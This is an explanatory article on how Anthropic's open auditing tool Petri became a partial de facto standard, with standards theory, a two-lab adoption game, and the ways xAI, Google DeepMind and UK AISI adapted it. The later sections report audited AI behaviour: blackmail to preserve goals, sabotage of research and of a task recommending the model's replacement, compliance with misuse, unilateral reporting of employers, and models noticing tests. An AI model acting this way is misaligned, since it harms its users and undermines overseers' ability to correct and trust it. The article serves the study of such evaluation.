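# De facto standardization when one AI developer's open safety tool is adopted industry-wide

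## What a de facto standard is, and what AI developers release openly

A de facto standard is a tool or specification that becomes the common reference in a field through widespread use rather than formal approval. AI developers sometimes start this process by giving away software they first built to test, filter or study their own models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a testing tool called Petri in October 2025 and wrote that it hoped other AI developers would adopt it. Competitors that adopt such a tool do so for their own reasons, but if enough of them do, they will share a method designed by one developer for showing that a model is safe.

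### Three kinds of standard

*A Guide to Documentary Standards* (DeVaux, 2001), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists Microsoft's Windows, Sun's Java programming language and Hewlett-Packard's printer control language as de facto standards. In each case, a single company with great market power introduced a product, and widespread adoption made it a standard. Some formal definitions exclude such products. DeVaux quotes the definition used by the two main international standards bodies, which requires a document "established by consensus, and approved by a recognized body".

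A consensus standard is one that its makers agree on through an open, balanced procedure with rules for objections and appeals. *The ABC's of Standards Activities* (Breitenberg, 2009) gives the example of motor oil, which drivers choose by grades such as 10W-40 without knowing that the Society of Automotive Engineers worked out those grades in detail.

A legally mandated standard is one that firms must follow by law. Since December 2024, the European Union has required mobile phones that charge by cable to have a USB-C port, and it has required the same of laptops since April 2026, according to the European Commission's *Market developments, market fragmentation and technological progress of wired charging* (2026).

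A standard can move from one kind to another. The programming language C began inside Bell Laboratories, and national and international standards bodies later adopted it. The European charging rules refer to a technical specification that standards bodies had already published, so the legal mandate rests on a consensus standard. Market pressure can have much the same effect as law. Breitenberg notes that informed buyers of health care products often insist on compliance with every relevant voluntary standard, which leaves manufacturers little choice.

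### The tests in Circular A-119

The US government has written down what makes a standard a consensus standard. The Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-119, Revised*, an instruction to federal agencies that took effect in its present form in January 2016, tells them to use consensus standards in preference to standards that the government writes for itself. The circular counts test methods as standards, so a procedure for testing AI models is the sort of thing it could cover. To qualify, a standards body needs a process with five attributes:

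- Openness: interested parties can take part on non-discriminatory terms, and the procedures are transparent.
- Balance: a broad range of parties has meaningful involvement, and no single interest dominates the decisions.
- Due process: the body publishes its procedures, gives adequate notice, allows enough time to review drafts and prepare objections, lets participants see one another's views, and resolves conflicts impartially.
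- Appeals: an impartial process exists for procedural appeals, that is, for complaints about how the body reached its decision.
- Consensus: the participants reach general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after fair and open consideration of comments and objections.

A company that alone decides what goes into the official version of its tool cannot pass the balance test, whatever its intentions. It can be partly open by publishing the code and inviting suggestions, but an outsider whose suggestion is rejected can appeal only if the company chooses to set up a procedure.

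### What a shared standard is supposed to deliver

Standards procedures are slow and expensive, but organisations accept them because they expect a shared standard to bring benefits. For AI safety tools, the benefits that matter are comparable results, lower cost, predictable versions, a fair hearing for objections, and legal recognition.

The most obvious benefit of a standard is comparable results. DeVaux writes that a good test method gives a laboratory consistent results when it repeats a test, and lets other laboratories reproduce them. Breitenberg warns that different test methods can produce very different results for the same characteristic. Both guides therefore accept that a testing standard may have to prescribe the details of the procedure, whereas a product standard would do better to state only the required performance. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety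 Risks* (2025) predicts that open technical standards will make AI developers' safety work easier to compare and audit. At present there is often little to compare. Industry participants in *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of the people who build AI safety benchmarks, described relying heavily on internal evaluations, which companies rarely share.

A shared test saves money because it only has to be built once. DeVaux gives the example of American police departments, about 90% of which are small and cannot afford to write their own standards. Before a federal institute set minimum standards for their equipment, they had to rely on manufacturers' untested claims and other buyers' opinions. A small AI developer that wants to test its model for deception may be in a similar position, because building the test environments and reading the transcripts takes staff it may not have.

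Predictable versions let users know which edition of a test a result refers to and when the next edition is due. Under the American rules that DeVaux described in 2001, a standards body had to begin reviewing a national standard within four years of its approval and finish within five, with extensions allowed up to ten. DeVaux counted the possible ten-year wait as a disadvantage, and it would be a severe one for AI. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes standards for releasing AI models, calls the formal international processes slow compared with the pace of AI capabilities. *Between Rigor and Reality*, however, found no established norms for when to revise or retire an AI safety benchmark.

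A fair hearing means that anyone with a direct and material interest in a consensus standard has the right to state a position, have the standards body consider it, and appeal. But Breitenberg concedes that the cost of taking part makes it difficult or impossible for small firms and non-industry representatives to be active, and that consumers often lack the technical knowledge to contribute. Consensus procedure is therefore a demanding test to apply to a company's tool, and consensus bodies themselves do not always meet it.

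Legal recognition takes several forms. US agencies must use consensus standards in their regulations and purchasing unless the law or practical obstacles prevent it, and they must report the exceptions. NIST's *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2025) continues a series that began in 1997. In the European Union, a product that follows a "harmonised" standard, written by a recognised European body in support of a law, is presumed to meet that law's essential requirements. A 2004 US statute gives some relief from antitrust liability to standards bodies that have the five attributes in Circular A-119. A body does not qualify merely by calling its work standard-setting. Competition Policy International (2019) reported that the US Department of Justice told a court that whether AMTSO, a group that sets standards for testing anti-malware products,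 qualified was still an open question of fact.

The circular also allows for de facto standards. Where no consensus standard would serve, agencies should consider other standards that meet their needs, produce good technical and economic results, and are "widely utilized in the marketplace". The notice of the revision, the Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), explains that many commenters wanted this flexibility, particularly for emerging technologies whose standards may not follow the full consensus procedure. A company's tool can therefore gain some official standing through wide use, though not the preference given to consensus standards.

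### Three kinds of tool, and their layers

AI developers have released three main kinds of tools for safety work. An evaluation harness is software that runs tests on a model, records the results and scores them. A safety classifier is a model that labels text or images as allowed or harmful under a stated policy. An interpretability library is software for examining a model's internal computations.

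Government bodies and research groups also build such tools. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, publishes documentation for Inspect, a harness that works with models from more than 20 providers. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) reports that interviewees from the research group EleutherAI and the company Hugging Face both cited systematic, reproducible evaluation as a key motive for building a harness, yet the two organizations built different ones.

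"Adopting" a tool can mean several things, because an adopter can use some of its layers without the others. In Petri, for example, a researcher writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of a scenario to test. An auditor model then plays out the scenario with the target model, the one under test, and invents the users and software tools that the scenario needs. A judge model then scores the transcript. One seed in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* has the auditor play a person near the start of a manic episode who tries to win the target's support for irrational plans.

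| Layer | In Petri | What an adopter can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The program that runs the auditor against the target and sends the transcript to the judge | Modify a copy, or build parts of it into other software |
| Default scenarios | 111 seed instructions in the first release | Write new ones |
| Scoring rubric | Dimensions such as deception and sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise) | Substitute other dimensions |
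| Models the tool calls | An auditor and a judge | Choose a different model for either role |
| Published results | Anthropic's scores for 14 models in its first trial | Disregard them, or run new tests |

Developers can adopt the code without adopting the rubric. The seeds and the scoring dimensions are both optional settings in the current documentation, Meridian Labs' *inspect_petri*. An earlier tutorial, Petri's *Customize judge*, shows how to replace the rubric with three one-line dimensions: deception, attempts to disable or bypass oversight, and potential for real-world harm. Anthropic wrote at the release that it expected users to refine its trial metrics or build new ones.

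This freedom makes results harder to compare. Two developers could truthfully report that they had tested for deception with Petri while using different scenarios, rubric wording and judges, and their scores would then be weak evidence of which model was more deceptive. The tutorial advises keeping the dimensions fixed when comparing runs. Phone chargers have the same problem. The European Commission's study found that over 60% of device owners had at least once had trouble using a charger other than the one that came with their device, and the Commission explains that some products have a USB-C port but don't follow the full USB specifications.

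The layers also differ in how much judgement they contain. Circular A-119 tells agencies that a mainly empirical method of measurement will ordinarily need less scrutiny than a standard that includes less objective factors. Code that stages a conversation and saves the transcript is mostly empirical, but a rubric that defines sycophancy, or sets how much weight an instance of it gets, involves more judgement. A developer that keeps another company's rubric accepts that company's view of good behaviour along with its software.

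Some safety tools are hard to separate from their developer's policy. A conventional safety classifier learns from thousands of examples that its developer has labelled under a policy, so changing the policy means retraining the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a classifier that instead reads a policy written by the adopter along with each piece of content, so an adopter can use the model without accepting OpenAI's definition of harm.

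### What the user holds if the developer withdraws

People use "open" for releases that differ widely in what they give users. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, uses "open" instead of "open source" to include models whose developers have published only some components. An organisation that depends on a rival's tool can judge its openness by what the organisation would still have if the rival stopped supporting it.

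A user of open-source code has a complete copy of the program and a licence to change and share it. If the developer stops work, the user loses future updates but can maintain a fork, a separate copy that the user controls.

A user of an open-weight model has its trained parameters and can keep running it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is an open-weight model released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and deploy it. Other licences carry more conditions. Weights are harder to repair than code, because a user without the training data can adjust the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

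The developer of a free hosted service runs the model on its own computers and returns a label or score for each request. When the service ends, the user keeps only the past results and the software it wrote to request them. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* therefore counts the French developer Mistral's moderation service as a closed tool. Perspective API, Google's free service for scoring the toxicity of comments, belongs in the same group.

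One tool can combine these positions. Petri's code is open source, but its auditor and judge may be commercial models hosted by their developers. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, whose *Running Audits* uses a Claude model as the auditor in its sample configuration. An adopter that followed this configuration would control its copy of the code but still depend on Anthropic for the model that conducts the tests. If Anthropic retired that model, the adopter could switch to another, but its new results might not be comparable with its old ones.

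When rivals adopt one AI developer's tool, one question is how far they get comparable results, lower costs, predictable versions, a fair hearing for objections and legal recognition without a standards body behind the tool. Another is whether the developer gains a say in how its rivals show that their models are safe, and if so, through which layers of the tool.

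## How separate adoption decisions settle on one tool

A network effect is the gain each user of a product gets when others use it too. A telephone, for example, is more useful to its owner when more people have one. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) distinguishes direct effects like this from indirect ones, in which a product with many users attracts suppliers of things that work with it, as Windows attracts software developers. Both could apply to a safety tool. A developer that tests its model with the same tool as its rivals can compare its results with theirs, and a widely used tool may attract outside researchers who write new scenarios for it.

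### Tipping

In 1985, the economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro modelled markets in which buyers care how many other people will use each product, and so choose partly by guessing what others will choose. If most buyers expect one product to win, they may buy it for that reason and so make it win. A market "tips" when one product's lead attracts more users, who increase the lead, until few people have a reason to choose anything else.

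The same guessing can hold a new product back. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, notes that network effects make a standard self-enforcing once it exists but hard to establish, because firms and users wait to see whether it will succeed. Some markets never settle on one product. Simcoe and Watson (2016), in *Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering*, discuss markets where incompatible products have persisted despite network effects, with cases drawn from railway gauges, modems, instant messaging and others.

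A market does not necessarily settle on the best product. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which some economists regard as an inferior layout that won because typists had already learned it. Others dispute the evidence and argue that users will normally move to a better technology if the gain outweighs the expense and effort of switching. Farrell and Simcoe consider the question hard to answer because researchers cannot randomly assign early leads to products and compare the results.

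### Four paths to a common choice

Farrell and Simcoe describe four ways in which firms can make their products work together:

- Separate adoption. Each firm chooses for itself, and a de facto standard emerges if enough of them choose the same thing. This can be quick, but firms that chose the losing technology may have wasted their investment, and cautious users may put off choosing at all.
- Negotiation. Firms compare the options in a standards committee and try to agree on one before they commit themselves.
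- Following a leader. A firm, large customer or government with enough influence picks a standard, and others go along with it. Walmart did this for the radio tags that track goods by committing itself to one specification.
- Converters and multi-homing. Firms translate between systems, or use several at once ("multi-homing"), as shops do when they accept several kinds of payment card.

There is little data on how often each path occurs. Farrell and Simcoe cite one estimate, made with help from the chip maker Intel, for 250 compatibility standards in a typical laptop. Individual companies had produced 20% of them, industry consortia 44% and accredited standards bodies 36%. Single-company standards are thus a normal part of the computer industry, though a minority.

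### Two labs with a tool each

A small game shows why separate choices often fail to produce a standard. Suppose two AI developers, Lab A and Lab B, have each built a tool for testing models. Each lab either insists on its own tool or switches to the other's. The payoffs below are invented, with Lab A's listed first.

| | B insists on its own tool | B switches to A's tool |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists on its own tool** | 2, 2 | 10, 6 |
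| **A switches to B's tool** | 6, 10 | 0, 0 |

A shared tool is worth 6 to each lab, and its owner gets 4 more because it already knows the software and chose the defaults to suit its own work. If both labs keep their own tools, each gets 2, because their tests work but they can't compare results. If each switches to the other's tool, they still can't compare results, and they gain nothing from the effort of switching.

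Two outcomes are stable: A insists and B switches, or B insists and A switches. In either case, neither lab would gain by changing its own choice. But the labs are in identical positions, so the payoffs don't determine which one should switch.

If the labs choose at the same time without talking, the only equilibrium that treats them alike is a mixed one, in which each lab chooses at random with probabilities that give the other the same expected payoff from insisting as from switching. If B insists with probability *p*, A expects 2*p* + 10(1 − *p*) from insisting and 6*p* from switching. These are equal when *p* = 5/7, or about 71%. By the same calculation, A also insists with probability 5/7.

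The labs end up with the same tool only when one insists on its own and the other switches, which has a probability of 2 × 5/7 × 2/7, or about 41%. Both insist about half the time (51%), and in the remaining 8% of cases they swap tools. Each lab's expected payoff is 30/7, or about 4.3. If either lab were certain to switch and the other knew it, the lab that switched would do better, with a payoff of 6.

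### What a committee adds

Suppose instead that the labs take the matter to a committee that always reaches agreement and is equally likely to pick either tool. Each lab then expects 8, the average of 10 and 6. But agreement takes time, and a test for today's models may be worth less by the time the committee agrees. If the value falls by 10% each quarter, an agreement reached after five quarters is worth 4.7, which still beats the 4.3 from choosing separately, but after six quarters it is worth slightly less than 4.3. If the value falls by only 5% a quarter, the committee can take up to twelve quarters and still do better than separate choices.

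*Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares firms that choose through a committee with firms that act separately. In its general model, the committee is slower but more likely to reach a common choice, and it gives better results even after allowing for the value of speed.

The game with two labs helps explain why delay does not cancel the committee's advantage. Suppose that at each quarterly meeting each lab either holds out or concedes, and that they toss a coin if both concede. A lab can always concede at the first meeting and get at least 6, so it will hold out only if it expects to do at least as well by waiting. If payoffs shrink by 10% per quarter, each lab has about a 14% chance of conceding at each meeting. They take nearly three quarters on average to agree, and each expects about 6.3. Delay loses them part of the 8 they could have had, but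 they still do better than the 4.3 they would expect from choosing separately.

This reasoning covers only delay that the labs choose. Drafting, notice periods and public comment also take time, and a lab cannot end them by conceding.

Farrell and Saloner also examined a mixture of the two methods, in which firms negotiate but any firm may commit irrevocably to its preferred standard. In their model, the mixture does better than the committee alone. In the example, if Lab A commits to its own tool while the committee is still arguing, Lab B's best reply is to switch to that tool and get 6, which ends the delay. The danger is that both labs commit to their own tools at the same meeting and are left with 2 each.

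An outsider can also break a deadlock. In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, Farrell and Simcoe (2011) found that a neutral party with no special knowledge of which proposal is better can improve on both a drawn-out negotiation and an immediate random choice. A government institute could play this part by picking one of two competing safety tests.

### When only one lab has a tool

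The game changes if Lab A has a tool, Lab B has none, and A releases its tool first. B no longer has to guess what A will do. It can adopt A's tool and get 6, or build its own and get 2 minus the cost of building it. B therefore adopts A's tool, A gets 10, and the labs immediately have a common tool without negotiating.

B gets more than the 4.3 it would have expected if both labs had owned tools and chosen separately, though less than the 8 from a committee that agreed immediately. A receives the owner's extra 4 for certain, instead of the even chance it would have had in a committee. A gives up little by releasing its tool, and secures a position it might otherwise have had to bargain for.

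The result depends on timing and trust. If B has already built a tool and used it on several of its models, it will want new results to be comparable with its past ones, and the labs face the first game again. B will also refuse A's tool if the fear that A will later change it to suit itself makes the tool worth less to B than building its own.

A firm that releases a tool therefore has a reason to give up some control over it. Farrell and Simcoe explain that a leading firm can convince others it will not exploit them later by handing its technology to a standards organisation, as Xerox did with the Ethernet networking protocol. They also warn that a leader's motives are hard to establish. One study describes Intel as acting in the whole industry's interest when it promoted the USB connector, while another argues that Intel manipulated a later version, USB 2.0, by delaying the release of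 technical details that competitors needed.

### How long committees take

In the example, the choice between a committee and separate adoption depends on the length of the committee's delay, which Simcoe measured for Internet standards. Simcoe collected proposals submitted between 1993 and 2003 to committees of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the consensus body that writes many of those standards. Proposals that became standards took an average of 774 days, a little over two years, from first submission to final revision.

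Some of this time goes into improving the technology. To find out how much was due to conflict between companies, Simcoe compared standards with documents that the IETF publishes but does not endorse as standards. These go through the same process but give firms much less to fight over, and they took 595 days on average. Simcoe tracked how long both kinds of document took as the Internet became commercial and the share of IETF participants from private companies rose from about 50% in 1993 to over 80% in 2001. Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, beyond any change in the time for unendorsed documents. For a typical standard, this came to about eight months.

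A delay of 774 days is about eight and a half quarters. In the example with two labs, an agreement reached that late would be worth 3.3 to each lab if the value fell by 10% a quarter, less than the 4.3 from choosing separately. If the value fell by 5% a quarter, the agreement would be worth 5.2. So the case for a committee depends heavily on how quickly a test goes out of date, and tests of AI models probably go out of date faster than Internet protocols did in the 1990s.

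Farrell (1996), in *Choosing the Rules for Formal Standardization*, suggests starting early to reduce delay, as well as changing voting rules and intellectual property policy. Simcoe's results support an early start, since disputes took longer once more money was at stake. But in AI safety, an early committee would have to standardise methods that researchers are still working out.

The European Union has been even slower to produce AI standards. CEN and CENELEC, two of the recognised European standards bodies, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. On 22 May 2023, the European Commission asked them for standards to support the AI Act (iTeh, *M/593*). Euronews (2025) reported that the standards, originally due by August 2025, would not be ready until 2026. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs a consortium on AI quality, described heated debates among the hundreds of experts involved about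 working methods, participation rules and governance.

In October 2025, the month Anthropic released Petri, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The drafts would still go to public consultation, but if the response was favourable, the bodies would save time by skipping the final vote and leaving any comments for the next version.

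The first of the standards, EN 18286, followed in July 2026, more than three years after the Commission's request. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, says the standard was adopted on 12 July and became applicable under EU law on 14 October. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which refers to the delayed preparation of standards, had meanwhile postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms to speed up European standardisation in general and give smaller companies more of a say, as EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reported.

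CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as a quality management standard that covers matters such as governance and documentation at companies that provide high-risk AI systems. It would therefore not have competed with Petri even if it had been on time. A developer that wants to know how to test a model for deception needs another source, and the closest one available may be a rival's published tool.

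### A protocol that needs other users

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) shows how quickly rivals can settle on one developer's specification when network effects are strong. It is a set of rules for connecting an AI application to outside software, such as a database or a calendar. Anthropic released it in November 2024, OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google DeepMind announced support in April.

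A common protocol appeals to developers largely because it reduces the number of connectors they must build. Connecting ten AI applications to 100 outside services takes 1,000 connectors if every pair needs its own. With a common protocol, each application and each service adds support once, for a total of 110 implementations. The protocol also becomes more useful to applications as more services support it, and vice versa. A rival with its own protocol would have had to persuade the services to support a second one.

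In December 2025 Anthropic donated the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. It became part of the new Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Xerox had done something similar with Ethernet, and Anthropic compares the donation to its later transfer of Petri to Meridian Labs. The two main rivals had adopted the protocol while Anthropic still controlled it, so they did not require neutral ownership before adopting it, though they may have expected it to follow.

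### Safety tools gain less from being shared

A developer can run a safety tool such as Petri on its own model and learn something useful even if nobody else has ever used it. A second user gives the first one results to compare with, and may also add scenarios or report bugs.

Farrell and Simcoe cite the management scholar Thomas Eisenmann's prediction that a single leader will tend to dominate when network effects are strong compared with users' demand for variety, using several systems at once is costly, and creating a new system is expensive.

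Developers want considerable variety in safety tests because different tests find different problems. Anthropic has released two tools for testing how models behave, Petri for a wide range of behaviours and Bloom for close study of a chosen one. Image formats show similar variety, with JPEG, GIF and PNG coexisting for decades because each suits a different use and most software can read them all. Developers also have reason to keep some of their tests private, since a model may learn to recognise scenarios that everyone uses.

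Running several tools takes computing power and staff time, but a developer can adopt a new one without giving up those it already uses. The UK AI Security Institute already had its own harness, Inspect, when it made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. The two tools work together, and Meridian Labs now maintains Petri alongside Inspect. This example is weaker evidence that developers would run two harnesses that did the same job.

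Small developers can least afford to build their own tool, so they are likely to adopt a released one whatever their rivals do. Their reason is cost rather than a network effect. A large developer can afford to write its own harness, so a rival's free tool saves it some work but is not essential.

In the two-lab game, no standard emerges if network effects are weak. Suppose each lab gets 7 instead of 2 when both insist on their own tools, because it learns most of what it wants to know from its own tests. Each lab then does better by insisting, whatever the other does. It gets 7 rather than 6 if the other insists, and 10 rather than 0 if the other gives way. The labs lose little without a standard, since each gets 7, compared with an average of 8 if they shared a tool.

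These payoffs, however, include only what the developers gain. Customers, regulators and independent researchers have to compare models from different developers, so they lose more when each developer uses its own test. If a regulator or a large customer began asking for results from one particular test, every developer that wanted its approval would have to run that test, even if it also ran others. The scores would be comparable only if the developers used the same scenarios, rubric and judge model as well as the same code.

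## How xAI and Google DeepMind adapted Anthropic's Petri, and whether results can be compared

At least two of Anthropic's competitors have built safety tests on Petri. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes results from an internal tool based on Petri 2.0. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) introduces Google DeepMind's Petri-based tool of the same name. Both companies kept Petri's basic method but used their own scenarios, so their results come from different tests.

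### How an audit works

A Petri audit has six steps:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction. One example from Anthropic asks whether models will use blackmail to preserve their goals, and has the target play "Alex", an email oversight system at a fictional company.
2. The auditor model reads the seed and makes a plan. It writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) and defines tools for the target, such as an email account.
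3. The auditor writes to the target as a user would. If the target uses a tool, the auditor makes up the result, because no real inbox or file exists.
4. The auditor adapts to what the target does. If the target refuses, or says that it may be in a test, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another approach.
5. The auditor ends the conversation or reaches a limit on the number of turns, which researchers often set at 30. This leaves a transcript, sometimes with several branches.
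6. The judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on each dimension of the rubric. Researchers use the scores to pick out transcripts to read.

Because an audit takes only minutes of a researcher's time, Petri suits open-ended exploration. In Petri's first trial, Anthropic noticed that some models tried to report wrongdoing at the fictional companies they worked for. It then reran the scenarios, changing one feature at a time. Models reported more often when they had more autonomy, when the company's leaders were complicit and when the wrongdoing was more serious. But some tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, which suggests they were partly following a familiar story about whistleblowers.

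*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of discovery from scoring, where a buyer or regulator needs a repeatable number. The paper classifies Petri as a discovery tool but also tests whether Petri can produce reliable scores.

Petri runs on Inspect, a test harness from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), so a developer that uses Petri as released also depends on AISI's software. Researchers also use Inspect for other tests. In *Audit tools of the trade*, for example, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) ran two benchmarks from Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests for Inspect.

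### Who uses Petri

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI used a pre-release version to build tests for Sonnet 4.5.

AISI later changed Petri substantially. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research if they worked as research assistants inside an AI company. They found that the auditor in the public version of Petri could invent suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results. So they studied how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, communicates with its model, and built an imitation of it on top of Petri. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared transcripts from the two versions, it picked AISI's as less like a test 74% of the time.

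xAI wrote its seeds by hand and used its tool to measure cooperation with misuse, sycophancy and sabotage. The audit found some things that had got worse. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 went along with it in 32% of cases, compared with 16% for Grok 4. xAI attributes this to the newer model's greater obedience to system prompts.

The same card includes tests from two of xAI's competitors. In Anthropic's sycophancy test, a user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer, and the score is the share of responses that the suggestion changes. Grok 4.20 changed its answer in 4% of cases, down from 7% for Grok 4. In OpenAI's MakeMeSay, one model tries to get another to say a codeword within 15 turns without saying it first. Grok 4.20 succeeded in 8% of games against a version of Grok 3 Mini. A developer that chose a different opponent could get a very different success rate.

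Google DeepMind's researchers found Petri limited as a test of sabotage. They designed Gram to examine intentional sabotage by AI coding and research agents. Lindner and colleagues ran Gemini models through 17 simulated deployments that gave them an incentive to sabotage, and found misbehaviour in about 2–3% of runs. They attributed many of these cases to "overeagerness", in which a model plays a role too enthusiastically or pursues its assigned goal too hard.

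These cases show that competitors have used Petri, but not that its use is industry-wide. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) states that leading labs increasingly rely on auditing tools such as Petri before releasing models. Its references include OpenAI's reports on o1 and GPT-5, but OpenAI published both before Petri came out.

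A Petri test of a company's model does not show that the company itself uses Petri. Anthropic has used Petri on models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot. Slater and colleagues report that independent researchers used it in a safety evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It is still unknown whether OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers, including Moonshot, run Petri internally. The documented adopters are two rival developers with modified versions, one government institute and several research groups.

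### Why similar rates can mean different things

Anthropic has published one large comparison that holds most of the settings fixed. *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran each target through 181 seeds twice, once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor and once with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which produced 362 transcripts per target. Three judges, Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, each scored every transcript, giving 1,086 scores per target.

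Even with this design, Anthropic warns that the scores are meaningful mainly in relative terms. A model can show a behaviour only in scenarios that give it an opportunity, and the number of such scenarios in the set is largely arbitrary. If Anthropic added 50 seeds that tempted models to deceive users, every model's deception score could rise even if the models hadn't changed. If one model scores higher than another on the same seeds, that is some evidence that it has a greater tendency to deceive, but a score of 0.05 doesn't mean that a model deceives 5% of its users.

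The relative reading fails when each developer uses its own seeds. The three Petri-based sabotage tests differ in almost everything except their ancestry:

| | xAI | Lindner and colleagues | Souly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Grok | Gemini | Claude and GPT-5 |
| Situation | The target has evidence that its user or operator is doing serious harm | Simulated agent work with an incentive to sabotage | Research tasks at an AI company |
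| Measure | Share of scenarios with subversive action | Share of runs with misbehaviour | Judge's flags, then human review |
| Result | 14% against users and 4% against xAI, for Grok 4.20 | About 2–3% | No confirmed sabotage |

xAI tested whether Grok would act against people with highly unethical aims, and gives the example of someone intentionally flooding a village. xAI counts obstructing such a plan as sabotage, though some people would want a model to do it. A model that did nothing would score better on xAI's measure, whether or not that was the right decision. This table therefore doesn't show that Grok is several times more likely than Gemini to sabotage its users.

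xAI's figures are more useful for comparing Grok models with one another. On the sabotage audit against users, Grok 4 scored 23%, Grok 4.1 scored 22% and Grok 4.20 scored 14%. If xAI used the same settings for all three, this is evidence of improvement.

The choice of scenarios can reverse the ranking of two models. In the invented example below, two labs use identical code and run 100 audits each. Lab B's model is more prone to sabotage both with and without strong provocation, but Lab B uses fewer scenarios with strong provocation.

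| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage rate under strong provocation | 20% | 30% |
| Sabotage rate in ordinary work | 5% | 10% |
| Audits with strong provocation | 80 | 20 |
| Audits of ordinary work | 20 | 80 |
| Cases of sabotage | 16 + 1 = 17 | 6 + 8 = 14 |
| Reported rate | 17% | 14% |

Lab B's model looks safer. If both labs had split their audits evenly between the two kinds of scenario, Lab A would have reported 12.5% and Lab B 20%.

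The labs could also get different rates from the same transcripts. Suppose the target sabotages a task, and the auditor then rolls the conversation back twice and gets honest work both times. A lab that counts only the last branch records no sabotage, one that counts sabotage in any branch records one case, and one that averages over branches records a third of a case. Souly and colleagues therefore report all three figures.

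A researcher who worked on Gram has objected to Petri's approach on similar grounds, arguing for close analysis of specific behaviours instead of averages that reduce a complicated profile to a few numbers. Google DeepMind's results support the objection. In one scenario, Gemini models had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing them, and they sabotaged the task in 6.2% of runs. When the researchers removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights, the rate fell to 0.2%. An average over all the scenarios would hide that sentence's effect.

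A developer choosing between two versions of a model, or a customer choosing between two suppliers, needs some kind of summary of the models' behaviour. Anthropic calls turning behaviour into metrics "inherently reductive" and advises users to read the transcripts as well as the scores, but it still considers coarse measurements useful for deciding where to look.

### Adopters change the defaults

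Research groups that use Petri often keep its underlying system but replace what it measures. *Distill to Detect* and two other papers from 2026 show how different the new measures can be from the originals.

*Distill to Detect* (2026) looks for hidden preferences deliberately trained into a model. Petri's default seeds and rubric target misaligned behaviour in general and would have missed many of these preferences, so the researchers wrote new seeds, a new scoring procedure and a new prompt for the auditor. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes audits that use a separate seed and rubric for each type of failure and are scored on the worst behaviour anywhere in the conversation. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, stayed closer to the original, but used only the 101 of 173 default seeds they chose as relevant to misalignment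 and 8 of the 38 scoring dimensions, chosen because models differed on them.

Petri's defaults have also changed. It had 111 seeds in October 2025 and 181 in January 2026, while Jose and Stastny counted 173. Such changes cause version drift, in which results change because of the tool rather than the model. Anthropic also rewrote many of the original seeds for Petri 2.0 to make them more realistic, so scores on the "same" scenario may not be comparable across versions.

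Petri's third version separates the auditor from the target so that users can modify each independently, and it connects to Bloom, Anthropic's other testing tool. An add-on called Dish runs the target inside the software that would surround it in real use.

### How much the auditor and judge matter

Gautam and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores comes from the target and how much from the models that test it. They ran their own tool, SimpleAudit, which has the same three roles as Petri, on eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios with different combinations of target, auditor and judge.

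Their measure, partial eta squared, runs from 0 to 1 and shows how strongly one factor is associated with the scores after allowing for the others. The target had a value of 0.52, the auditor 0.28 and the judge 0.25 (the values need not add up to 1). After they added GPT-5 as an auditor and judge, the target's value fell to about 0.46 and the auditor's rose to about 0.39.

Differences between judges affect comparisons less than these values suggest. If one judge is stricter than another with every target, all the scores fall together and the gap between two targets remains. An auditor, however, can change the gap itself. Gautam and colleagues found that a very strong auditor made even the safer models fail, so the differences between models disappeared. Such an auditor is useful for finding weaknesses but makes the test worse at ranking models.

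A weak judge is a more serious problem than a strict one. The smallest model tested as a judge gave minor or passing ratings to 44% of the failures that GPT-5 rated severe. The two largest local models did so for about 10%.

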